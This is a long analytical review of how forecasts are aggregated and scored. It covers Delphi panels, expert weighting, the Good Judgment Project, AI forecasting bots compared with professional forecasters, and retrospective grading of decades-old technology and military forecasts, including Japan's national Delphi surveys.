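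Very high guesses can badly distort an average. When Lorenz's students guessed the population density of Switzerland, which was 184 people per square kilometre, the average of their first guesses was 2,644 and the median was 130. Guesses about when a technology will arrive often have a similar long tail, since some people answer "in 50 years" or "never". Taking the median limits the effect of these answers without anyone having to meet.

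### Small groups that reason together

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) let people discuss their answers, whereas Lorenz's students and the people in the decentralised networks had exchanged numbers without reasons. The 5,180 participants, the audience at a live event, first wrote down their own answers to eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Afterwards, everyone answered all eight again alone.

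The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Answering a second time does not explain the gain, because answers improved by less than 3% on questions the groups had not discussed. A 1973 experiment by Gustafson and colleagues also found that estimates made with discussion were more accurate than independent ones, but it could not rule out the effect of a second attempt because its independent participants answered only once.

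The gain depended on combining the answers of several groups. One or two groups did no better than if their five or ten members had averaged their answers without debating. Opinions converged within each group, as they had in Zurich, but the groups moved apart from one another, so some of their errors cancelled when Navajas and colleagues averaged them. The average of five revised answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of the whole auditorium's first answers. A single large committee holds only one debate, so it has no other groups' answers to average with its own.

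The groups did more than average their members' guesses. Their answers were less biased than the average of those guesses and beat seven mechanical rules for combining the first estimates, including the median. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much various procedures had contributed to their agreement. "We shared arguments and reasoned together" averaged 7.7, while "We averaged our estimates" scored between 3.5 and 5.

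Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, moved the experiment into chatrooms so that they could read the arguments. With 500 people in groups of four, the answers groups agreed on were again more accurate than the average of first guesses. Groups that broke the problem into parts, for instance by treating the Eiffel Tower as 100 storeys of 3.5 metres each, made smaller errors than groups that only combined their numbers.

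To test whether the technique caused the improvement, the researchers randomly assigned 30 groups to break the problems down and another 30 to share and combine their first estimates. The groups that broke the problems down were more accurate, but the difference was modest and only just statistically significant. In a third study, people who used the technique in groups improved more than people who used it alone.

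The experiments conflict less than their titles suggest, because they tested different things. Lorenz and colleagues measured what happens when a single group sees numbers without reasons. Navajas and colleagues measured what happens when many small groups reason separately and someone averages their answers. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) describes a computer model that reproduced an earlier experiment's findings. It calls the question of whether influence helps or harms "ill-defined", because the answer depends on how diverse and accurate people are at the start. For a Delphi panel, the written reasons may therefore matter more than the median.

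### Weighting experts by their scores

Another way to improve on a plain average is to question the experts separately and give some of their answers more weight than others. The best-developed version is the "classical model" of Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology. The analyst asks each expert the client's questions, along with others from the same field whose answers the analyst knows, or will soon know, but the expert does not.

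For every question, the expert gives three figures. The expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of lying below the lowest, an even chance of lying below the middle one, and a 5% chance of lying above the highest. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the lowest figure, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above. The analyst compares these expected shares, *p*, with the observed shares, *s*, by calculating

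*D* = Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*),

summed over the four intervals. With *N* questions, 2*ND* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom if the expert is perfectly calibrated. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck.

Overconfidence lowers scores sharply on this measure. An expert whose ranges miss the true answer on six of ten questions, with three answers above the range and three below, scores about 0.002. An expert whose ranges contain all ten true answers, five on each side of the middle figure, scores about 0.55, almost 300 times as much.

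An expert could protect this score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke added a score for informativeness, which rises as the expert's figures become more concentrated compared with a flat distribution over the whole plausible range. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight, and the analyst usually sets the cutoff where the combined forecast scores best. Calibration affects the weights most because experts' calibration scores differ far more than their informativeness scores.

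Critics objected that the analyst chooses the weights to fit the known answers, so a test on the same answers is bound to favour performance weighting. Colson and Cooke addressed this in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), using 33 studies made between 2006 and 2015. They calculated the weights from 80% of each study's known-answer questions, scored the combined forecast on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that strong would happen about once in a thousand tries.

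On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted forecasts won because they were about twice as informative as the equal-weighted ones, although they were less well calibrated. A regulator who worries most about surprises may prefer the wider ranges of an equal-weighted panel.

The test is also noisy, since a study with ten known-answer questions leaves only two for each check. With so few questions, a lucky expert can get most of the weight, and the forecast then loses the benefit of averaging. Most importantly, the held-out questions are of the same kind as those used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke showed that skill carries over from one checkable question to another, but could not show that it carries over to the questions a client cares about, whose answers are mostly unknown. The economists in the earlier comparisons showed little lasting difference in skill, and where experts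 are that similar, weighting them does little to improve the forecast.

### From almanac questions to new technologies

Almost all the group experiments used questions about facts that somebody could look up. Graefe and Armstrong cite evidence from Wright and Ayton that findings about calibration on general-knowledge questions don't apply to forecasts. The participants were mostly students or anonymous strangers with no reputations or budgets to defend, and they worked for minutes rather than months. Rowe and Wright similarly found that the typical laboratory version of Delphi differs so much from the original concept that it is difficult to generalise from the results.

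Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Dezecache and colleagues in which small groups predicted future events better than individuals or crowds did. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, a thesis, describes a field experiment on long-term forecasting problems in which prediction markets and Delphi performed equally, though both could have done well or badly.

The methods that worked best in the laboratory may be the hardest to apply to distant technologies. A group can work out the height of the Eiffel Tower from storeys because everyone roughly knows how high a storey is. A panel can break the arrival of a new kind of reactor into steps, but nobody has reliable figures for how long each step will take. Members who share a wrong assumption about one step will reach the same wrong date, however well they reason together. Green and colleagues recommend Delphi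 for nearly any estimation problem unless complexity or ignorance rules it out, and ignorance may well rule it out for forecasts decades ahead. National Delphi surveys of technology provide a more realistic test, and some of their predicted dates have now passed.

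## Forecasting tournaments: crowds, experts, government analysts and AI systems

A forecasting tournament puts the same questions about the future to every competitor and scores all the answers by one rule. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes such contests as a way to find out which people, teams or algorithms forecast more accurately on which topics. Unlike in most group experiments, nobody knows the answers when the competitors give their probabilities.

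### Political experts against simple rules

The tournaments grew out of a study of experts working alone. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, which raised the question of what "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). For about twenty years Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Most questions had three possible answers, and the experts gave a probability for each. For example, a country's economic growth might stay within its recent range, rise above it or fall below it. In total, Tetlock collected about 82,000 of these probabilities.

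He compared the experts with deliberately crude forecasting rules. One rule gave all three answers the same probability, and another assumed that the recent trend would continue. The average expert did about as well as the equal-probability rule and worse than the trend rule, and formal statistical models did better still. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than well-read experts from other fields. *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?*, a Good Authority article by members of Tetlock's later research team, reports more mildly that people often struggled to beat simple actuarial models even on their own subject.

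Experts who explained most events through one big idea made worse forecasts than those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily. The experts whom journalists consulted most also tended to be less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues, so a minister who calls the best-known specialist may get a less accurate forecast. Tetlock's result is evidence against relying on individual specialists' forecasts in politics, but it does not show how well the same people would have done if they had been given training and feedback and their answers had been averaged.

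### What the Good Judgment Project changed

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament in which university-based teams submitted daily probabilities for world events. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, at the University of Pennsylvania.

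*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years of the tournament, which had 199 questions that stayed open for 102 days on average. The project recruited more than 2,000 volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. They were not professional forecasters, but entry required a university degree, and almost two thirds had postgraduate training. Each person chose which questions to answer and could update a forecast at any time. The project paid them a flat fee and rewarded accuracy only with a place on the leaderboard.

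The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to training and to teams, so they could measure the effect of each. The training, a 45-minute online module, taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average the estimates of existing models and polls, and to watch for overconfidence. A different module, which taught people to imagine a wider range of futures, helped less.

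In the first year, the researchers compared volunteers who worked alone, volunteers who worked alone but saw the distribution of other people's forecasts, and volunteers in online teams of up to 25 who could argue and share news. In the middle weeks of a question, untrained volunteers in these groups scored 0.40, 0.39 and 0.33 respectively. Seeing other people's forecasts helped a little and hearing their reasons helped much more, which supports the laboratory evidence that comments matter more than medians in a Delphi study.

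At the end of the first year, the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters, 60 people who became the original superforecasters, into five elite teams. Their scores improved in the second year, whereas they should have fallen back towards the average if luck had put them at the top. Mellers et al. (2015) report in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* that the expected fall did not occur two years running.

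The table gives the second-year scores for questions that were open for at least a month. The project used Brier's original scale, which gives scores twice as high as the modern version, so someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.50.

| Forecasters in the second year | Forecasts made in the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
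| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters in elite teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, training alone cut the error by about 8%, teamwork alone by 18%, both together by 28%, and membership of an elite team by about half. The first three figures come from a randomised experiment. The last combines the effects of forecasters' own skill and of working with skilled teammates, because the best forecasters were not randomly split between elite and ordinary teams. The gain from training held up over time. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), which covers all four years, found improvements of 6% to 11%. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) examined 743 participants and found that the accurate ones tended to have higher cognitive ability, know more about politics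 and be more open-minded.

The project's final step was to combine the forecasts. Its statisticians gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then pushed the average towards 0% or 100%. A common formula for this "extremising" turns an average *p* into

*p*ᵃ / [*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ],

where *a* is a number above 1 that the analyst fits to earlier questions. With *a* = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. The reasoning is the same as for the four engineers who had each heard of a different battery breakthrough. If ten people reach 70% from different evidence, somebody who had seen all of it would be surer than any of them. If all ten read the same newspaper, 70% is already the right answer and the formula makes the group overconfident.

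Pavel Atanasov, a member of the project, and his colleagues later used 261 events to test how much the statistical methods improved accuracy. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was less accurate than the prices on a prediction market the project ran in parallel. After weighting and extremising, the teams' forecasts were more accurate than the market. By Tetlock's own account in *Superforecasting*, the project's combined methods beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

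### Analysts with secret information

The most quoted result of the tournament is that its best amateurs forecast about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read classified material. David Ignatius made the figure public in a *Washington Post* column in November 2013, without supporting scores. Such comparisons use data from a market that the intelligence agencies ran for their own staff. Thousands of cleared employees could trade there with points instead of money, and several hundred did so regularly.

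Goldstein and colleagues compared this market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions that both had answered. The market's average Brier score was 0.23 and the project's was 0.15, an error about 35% smaller. But the project's score came from the best of several methods it used to combine its volunteers' forecasts. In the project's own prediction market, the public traders did about as well as the analysts. Much of the 35% difference therefore comes from the advantage of a weighted, extremised average over a thinly traded market.

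Oliver, a commenter on a review of this evidence, also objects that the winning method drew on the thousands of volunteers in the project's surveys, only a small fraction of whom were superforecasters, so the study never compared superforecasters with analysts. It therefore doesn't support the popular claim that superforecasters beat analysts, although the analysts did lose to the wider crowd.

The traders weren't necessarily specialists in the countries they were betting on either. Anyone in the agencies with access could take part, so the tournament compared two crowds, one of which could read classified information. The result suggests that this information gave the analysts no visible advantage on these questions, which is surprising. The tournament offers little evidence on whether top generalists beat people who have spent their careers on the subject.

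Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, come closest to testing a crowd against an institution. They collected 41 intelligence reports from 2012 to 2014, each the agreed judgment of leading experts from several agencies, and turned 99 of their forecasts into questions for the internal prediction market. Since the reports used phrases such as "we cannot rule out" instead of numbers, five experienced analysts estimated the probability that each report implied. On average, the market's probability was 0.114 closer to the actual outcome. If an event happened and the report implied 60%, the market's probability would typically have been about 71%.

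That is a substantial lead on identical questions, but two features of the design weaken the comparison. First, readers sometimes interpreted a report months after it came out, and Stastny and Lehner used the market's price from the day the reader answered, so traders had newer information than the reports' writers. The readers also gave another estimate that allowed for later events. Second, the estimates depended on the readers' interpretations, which matched their own opinions so closely that the estimates may reflect the reader as much as the report. Mandel reanalysed the data in *Too soon to tell* (2019) and found that the readers' own forecasts, which each had made alone, were about as accurate as the market's.

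An institution's written forecasts can also score well. In Canada, Mandel and the former intelligence analyst Alan Barnes scored about 1,500 forecasts from one agency's strategic reports, and Mandel writes in Policy Options that the results give grounds for "cautious optimism". The analysts separated likely events from unlikely ones very well and erred mainly by being too cautious, whereas pundits are usually overconfident. No crowd answered the same questions, so we can't tell which source would have been more accurate. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, US agencies did not systematically score their estimates, so nobody could check whether they deserved their reputation for error.

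### AI systems against professional forecasters

AI systems also compete in forecasting tournaments, and by the summer of 2026 they had matched professional human forecasters on short-range questions. The clearest evidence comes from a series of contests run by Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. AI forecasting programs answer questions on subjects from elections to car deliveries, and ten people with excellent records on the platform answer a random share of the same questions.

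In the spring 2026 contest, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus chose the ten bots that scored best on the other questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not affect the selection, and combined their forecasts into one. It also combined the forecasts of the ten professionals, who had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had the last 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' answers.

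On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability the bots gave the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, for example 49% instead of 60%. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

| Contest | Bot team's score against professionals | Statistically clear win for professionals |
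|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

Wilson (2026) published the latest score, −0.26, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on 1 December. That is a difference of about a quarter of one percent in the probability given to the outcome. Professionals still do better as individuals, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

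Wilson also found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far behind a team of the best ten. The result matches the theory of averaging. The Good Judgment Project also got its best scores by choosing a few proven forecasters and combining their forecasts.

The other main comparison, ForecastBench, has produced a sharper dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it as a continuing test, with half of each round's questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites and the other half generated by software from data such as share prices and conflict records. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from the company Cassi AI, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the median superforecaster. Cassi's system also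 ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before.

Cassi's system moved ahead on market questions at the end of June 2026, sooner than forecasters had expected. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

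Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the result. In its reply, *Not So Fast*, the company objects that the human scores date from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. The institute has to estimate how those people would have done on the different questions that AI systems answer now, and it concedes that the estimate becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also complains that many questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, reward looking up data more than judgment.

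The objection about teamwork has good support, since the project's own experiment found that teams beat people working alone. The benchmark also favours the humans in one respect, because it compares each AI system with the median forecast of a crowd, here 39 superforecasters. Metaculus's contests largely resolve the problem of the old baseline, because the professionals there forecast in 2026, on the same questions as the AI systems, and could talk to one another. Good Judgment's reply cites Metaculus as showing that professionals led every contest by a large margin. That was true of the results available in July, but in September Metaculus published the near-tie from the spring.

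The company's remaining objection is that a system could score well by copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for each market question, and the institute had found that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that copying the price earns about 70.9 points on the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% earns 50. The superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6 in August 2026, so both improved on the price they saw. But 442 of the 527 entries that Dominus tested scored significantly worse than the market.

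Human superforecasters had also seen the prices in 2024, and some mentioned them when explaining their forecasts. The copying objection therefore applies to people as well as machines, and to any crowd that can see a good forecast before making its own.

### How far the results reach into technology

The main difference between technology forecasts and tournament questions is how far ahead they look. The Good Judgment Project's questions closed after about three months on average, and the longest stayed open for 418 days. In the second-year scores, everyone improved steeply as the closing date approached, because news was settling the question. First-week forecasts are therefore a better guide to long-range skill. In that week, untrained people working alone scored 0.46, barely better than the 0.50 they would have got by always answering 50% on a yes-or-no question.

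The superforecasters' lead was also proportionally smaller early on, with error 46% below that of untrained individuals in the first week and 73% below it in the last. In Tetlock's earlier study, experts' accuracy declined as they forecast further ahead, approaching chance at about five years. Tournaments partly reward prompt and careful reading of the news, which helps little with a question about a reactor or a computer due in 2045.

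The techniques carry over unevenly to emerging technology. Asking how often similar events have happened works for elections and coups, which are common, but badly for an invention with few precedents. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes a forecasting bot, attributes much of the bots' strength to their ability to base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. If that is right, AI systems may lose some of their advantage on technologies without such a history. Extremising is also riskier, because the analyst needs many resolved questions to learn how far to push the average forecast. Sharing reasons in a team needs no past record and should carry over best.

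Technology forecasters can be chosen by their scores on short-range questions, such as next year's battery prices or benchmark results. It is unknown whether people who do well on those also do well on twenty-year questions. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists answered questions with horizons up to 2100, but most of those questions won't be resolved for decades.

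Few studies compare forecasting accuracy by subject, and most are dated. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 language models, all since superseded, on Metaculus questions from 2024. All 12 scored worse on science and technology than on politics, though the science and technology questions may have been harder. A much larger study of human crowds, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, covered about a million resolved questions and contracts with horizons from hours to years. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), the crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

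Governments also need conditional forecasts, which tournaments have seldom scored. A regulator wants to compare what will happen if it adopts a rule with what will happen if it does not, but only one of those outcomes can be observed. Alexander lists such questions among the open problems for AI forecasters, and committees' answers to them are no easier to check.

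## Retrospective scoring of large sets of technology forecasts

Tournament questions usually close within months, so the quickest way to learn how technology forecasts turn out over decades is to check old ones. Several researchers have extracted dozens or hundreds of predictions from books, government reports and surveys dating from the 1960s onwards and checked which came true. The forecasters rarely gave probabilities and often described events loosely, so the scorers had to decide afterwards what counted as a success. Published success rates for forecasts more than ten years ahead range from 14% to 89%, and much of that variation comes from the scorers' rules and their choice of forecasts.

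### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed one hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported how a panel graded the list after the century ended. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field.

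Kahn and Wiener did far better in computing and communications than in the other fields their book covered. Albright's explanation is that computing and communications equipment was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so they had a trend to follow. Comparing a committee's computing forecasts with a specialist's transport forecasts would therefore mostly measure the difference between the two subjects.

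Reading "very likely" as 80% also allows a rough check of calibration. If 45 of the hundred innovations arrived on time, the average Brier score is 0.45 × 0.04 + 0.55 × 0.64 = 0.37, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. For computers and communication, where about 80% came true, the score on the same reading is 0.16 and calibration is almost perfect.

Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, was surprised by the panel's low figure and graded the hundred forecasts again. He found that 49% had clearly come true by the end of the century and another 25% were close. A more lenient grader could have counted both groups as correct and reported 74%.

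### Whether a technology arrives, and when

Many forecasters get the event right and the date wrong. Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, measured the two separately in a study of about 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department. They recorded whether each event had happened at all and whether it had happened close enough to the predicted date. The permitted error grew with the forecast's horizon, the time between making the forecast and the predicted date:

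|actual year − predicted year| ≤ 0.3 × (predicted year − year the forecast was made).

A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 counted as successful if the event happened between 1997 and 2003, and one made the same year for 2010 counted as successful if the event happened between 2004 and 2016.

According to the summary in Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), about 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those with longer horizons. Quantitative methods such as trend extrapolation were the most accurate on dates, while forecasts based on expert opinion had the highest number of events that eventually happened. Fye et al. concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. If that is right, officials should consult experts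 when deciding whether to prepare for a technology and extrapolate trends when drawing up a timetable.

A follow-up study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), did not support the first half of that advice. It applied the same 30% rule to forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, all with horizons of at least ten years. The forecasts covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

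| Method | Forecasts scored | Happened within the permitted time | Happened at all, early or late | Average error in years, if it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 49% | 67% | 5.4 |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 42% | 69% | 7.3 |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% | 5.0 |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% | 6.7 |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% | 10.1 |

Expert opinion came last in every column, including the one for whether the event happened at all. Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time and reported that every method beat it. The test doesn't support that claim, because it looked for methods that did significantly worse than guessing. Expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, which is worse than the estimate for guessing, though the difference could be chance. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, written for the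 grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the study, calls the random-guess comparison unconvincing.

The ranking of methods is also uncertain. Almost all the expert forecasts came from one document, a 1964 RAND study that used an early form of the Delphi method, so their errors are probably correlated. Many were also hard to score. The RAND experts expected soldiers to have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. They expected "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable". The three documents that used quantitative trends had success rates of 20%, 43% and 68%, a wider range than the gap between the best and worst methods in the table.

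The two studies' results also differ for long horizons. Mullins found success rates of 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those 11 to 20 years ahead and 36% for longer ones. Among the technology forecasts alone, 37% succeeded, compared with 14% in the earlier study for horizons beyond ten years. Both studies used the same scoring rule, so the choice of documents probably explains most of the difference. Open Philanthropy had picked the second set partly for analytical rigour, and Fye and colleagues had excluded forecasts more than 20 years ahead as outliers. The flat success rate does not mean that distant dates were as precise as near ones, because a 30-year forecast could be nine years out and still count as a success.

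### Why one set of military forecasts scored 0.76

Kott and Perconti obtained a much higher score in their own study of forecasts, published between 1991 and 2000, about the technology of ground warfare in 2020. They drew 81 statements, such as that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout, from five sources: a news magazine article, a think tank's report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, a US Army project and Ralph Peters's novel *The War in 2020*. The statements averaged 0.76 on a scale from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true.

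The score is probably high mainly because of how Kott and Perconti defined success. A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a tested and qualified prototype, a product on sale or a system in experimental use. The technology did not have to be widely adopted, and it could arrive any number of years early. Under the 30% rule, a forecast made in 1996 for 2020 would succeed only if the technology arrived between about 2013 and 2027. If a forecast weapon appeared in 2005, the forecast would fail that test but count as entirely true under Kott and Perconti's definition.

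Before grading the forecasts, they also dropped publications with few technical details and statements too vague to assess. They changed claims that a technology might be possible if research went well into plain statements that it would be available. This change could raise or lower a score, and it removed the forecasters' own estimates of their uncertainty.

The judges were ten senior US Army civilian scientists, each with 20 to 30 years of experience. When they disagreed, the final grade followed the prevailing opinion, with extra weight for those who knew the subject best. Their expertise helps in grading forecasts about artillery and sensors, but they had to guess what vague statements had meant, and people who have spent their careers developing military technology may be inclined to find that it works. Kott was the chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory and Perconti its director,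 and they present the result as support for using such forecasts to plan research spending.

Only 10 of the 81 statements received partial credit, and the other 71 received either 0 or 1. If only grades above a half count as successes, 59 statements succeeded, or 73%. Including those at exactly a half raises the figure to 81%. Kott and Perconti's most generous measure, 89%, counts every statement that pointed to an area where research had advanced and was still under way. That measure would probably have counted a 1970 prediction of fusion power by 2000 as correct.

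The forecasts on sensing, command and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those on weapons, vehicles and protection. Albright found a similar gap in Kahn and Wiener's list, and Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. The pattern appeared in three studies with different rules and judges, so it is more trustworthy than any of their overall success rates.

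### Japan's national Delphi surveys

Japan has the longest record of a government checking its own technology forecasts. Since 1971 it has run a national survey about every five years, in which thousands of experts estimate, over two Delphi rounds, when various developments will happen. In *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, Yokoo (2011) reports that expert panels later graded the topics of the first five surveys and found about 70% fully or partly realised.

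The panels didn't compare the predicted years with the actual ones, because the actual date was often hard to determine. The 70% therefore measures whether the experts asked about things that eventually happened. It isn't comparable to the 14% from Fye and colleagues, which depends on dates. Under the 30% rule, RAND's 1964 Delphi study succeeded in only 11 of 61 cases.

"Partly realised" could also mean very little. By the end of 2009, the panels had given that grade to one prediction that AI would mimic the brain's thought processes and another that human efforts would help balance the Earth's heat budget. Both appear in Yokoo's list of developments that came more than five years early.

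*Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), gives the grades each survey's topics received about twenty years after the survey. The first three columns of figures below are the institute's, and the last two show the results under more lenient rules.

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Score with half credit for "partly" | Score with full credit for "partly" |
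|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 28% | 36% | 36% | 46% | 64% |
| Second (1977) | 21% | 63% | 16% | 52.5% | 84% |
| Third (1982) | 20% | 51% | 29% | 45.5% | 71% |
| Fourth (1987) | 16% | 55% | 29% | 43.5% | 71% |
| Fifth (1992) | 10% | 58% | 32% | 39% | 68% |

The first survey ranks best of the five if only full realisation counts, second if partial realisation gets half credit, and worst if partial realisation gets full credit. The experts' answers and the grades are the same in each case.

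Japan's later surveys contained harder questions, so the steady fall in the share of topics fully realised doesn't show that its experts were getting worse. Topics that the experts expected to happen relatively soon made up 24% of the first survey and under 2% of the fifth. The institute also found that later surveys contained more topics about the widespread use of a technology. These depend on social conditions and are difficult to grade, so panels often chose "partly realised".

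A newer assessment, *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), relied more on documentary evidence. Researchers looked for press releases and media reports on 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. They sent doubtful cases to a network of specialists, and experienced forecasters checked the results. Again, about 70% of the topics were fully or partly realised. The assessment included only those fifth-survey topics that an earlier one had marked as unrealised, which should have lowered the figure. It was still not an outside audit, because it was commissioned by Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, which runs the surveys.

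The available dates in Yokoo's examples show errors in both directions. Experts in the second survey expected a practical way to stop cancer spreading through the body by 1993. The third, fourth and fifth surveys each gave a later date, reaching 2007 or later, and the ninth put general clinical use at 2032. In the sixth survey, conducted just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, experts predicted that livestock would be cloned from ordinary body cells in 2015. Yokoo attributes this miss to the method's use of a median, which hides the minority who expect a breakthrough.

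Some forecasts failed because a different technology solved the problem first. Respondents to the fifth survey expected nearly every country to be connected to an international network of digital telephone lines, known as ISDN, by 2004, but an alternative technology made it unnecessary. Around 30% of the unrealised topics from the fourth and fifth surveys had this explanation. An expert can therefore be wrong about the success of a particular device but right about the need it serves. The early surveys included forecasts of online reservations and shopping but did not mention the internet.

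### Futurists and a magazine's annual list

Scorecards of individual futurists vary even more, partly because futurists often grade themselves. By Hines's account, Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for bold predictions about computing, claimed that 78% of his forecasts were exactly right and only 3% wrong. Hines puts the accuracy of his own forecasts, his colleagues' and the editor Ed Cornish's at about 67%. These figures are not comparable with the panel's grades for Kahn and Wiener because the events and standards differ. Hines, who describes himself as normally a lenient marker, was noticeably stricter when he regraded Kahn and Wiener's list.

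In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Holden Karnofsky describes a better way to choose whom to score. He asked Arb Research to grade the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of science fiction. They had made many predictions about technology but were famous for their stories, so the sample did not depend on how accurate their predictions were. Karnofsky judged their record acceptable. This is some evidence that thoughtful people without special forecasting skill can make useful predictions about distant technology, but it doesn't show whether a trend line or a committee would have done better.

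In *Futurist predictions*, Luu graded well-known futurists much more harshly and gave the physicist Michio Kaku a success rate of 3%. The worst forecasters applied a few big ideas to every subject, which matches Tetlock's finding about political experts. Luu chose the more successful forecasters from memory and warns that this may have biased the comparison, so it better suggests which habits go with failure than how common good forecasters are. Grading many more people by one rule would help, and *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see* describes promising early attempts to automate parts of Arb's method.

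A magazine's annual list is closer to an institutional consensus forecast, because its editors consult experts and publish the choice in the magazine's name. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, examined the 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's *Technology Review* chose in 2001 and from 2003 to 2005. The editors had promised technologies that would soon profoundly affect the economy and daily life. Funk measured their effect by sales, mostly in 2015. Only four had sales above $10 billion: data mining, power grid control, biometrics and distributed storage.

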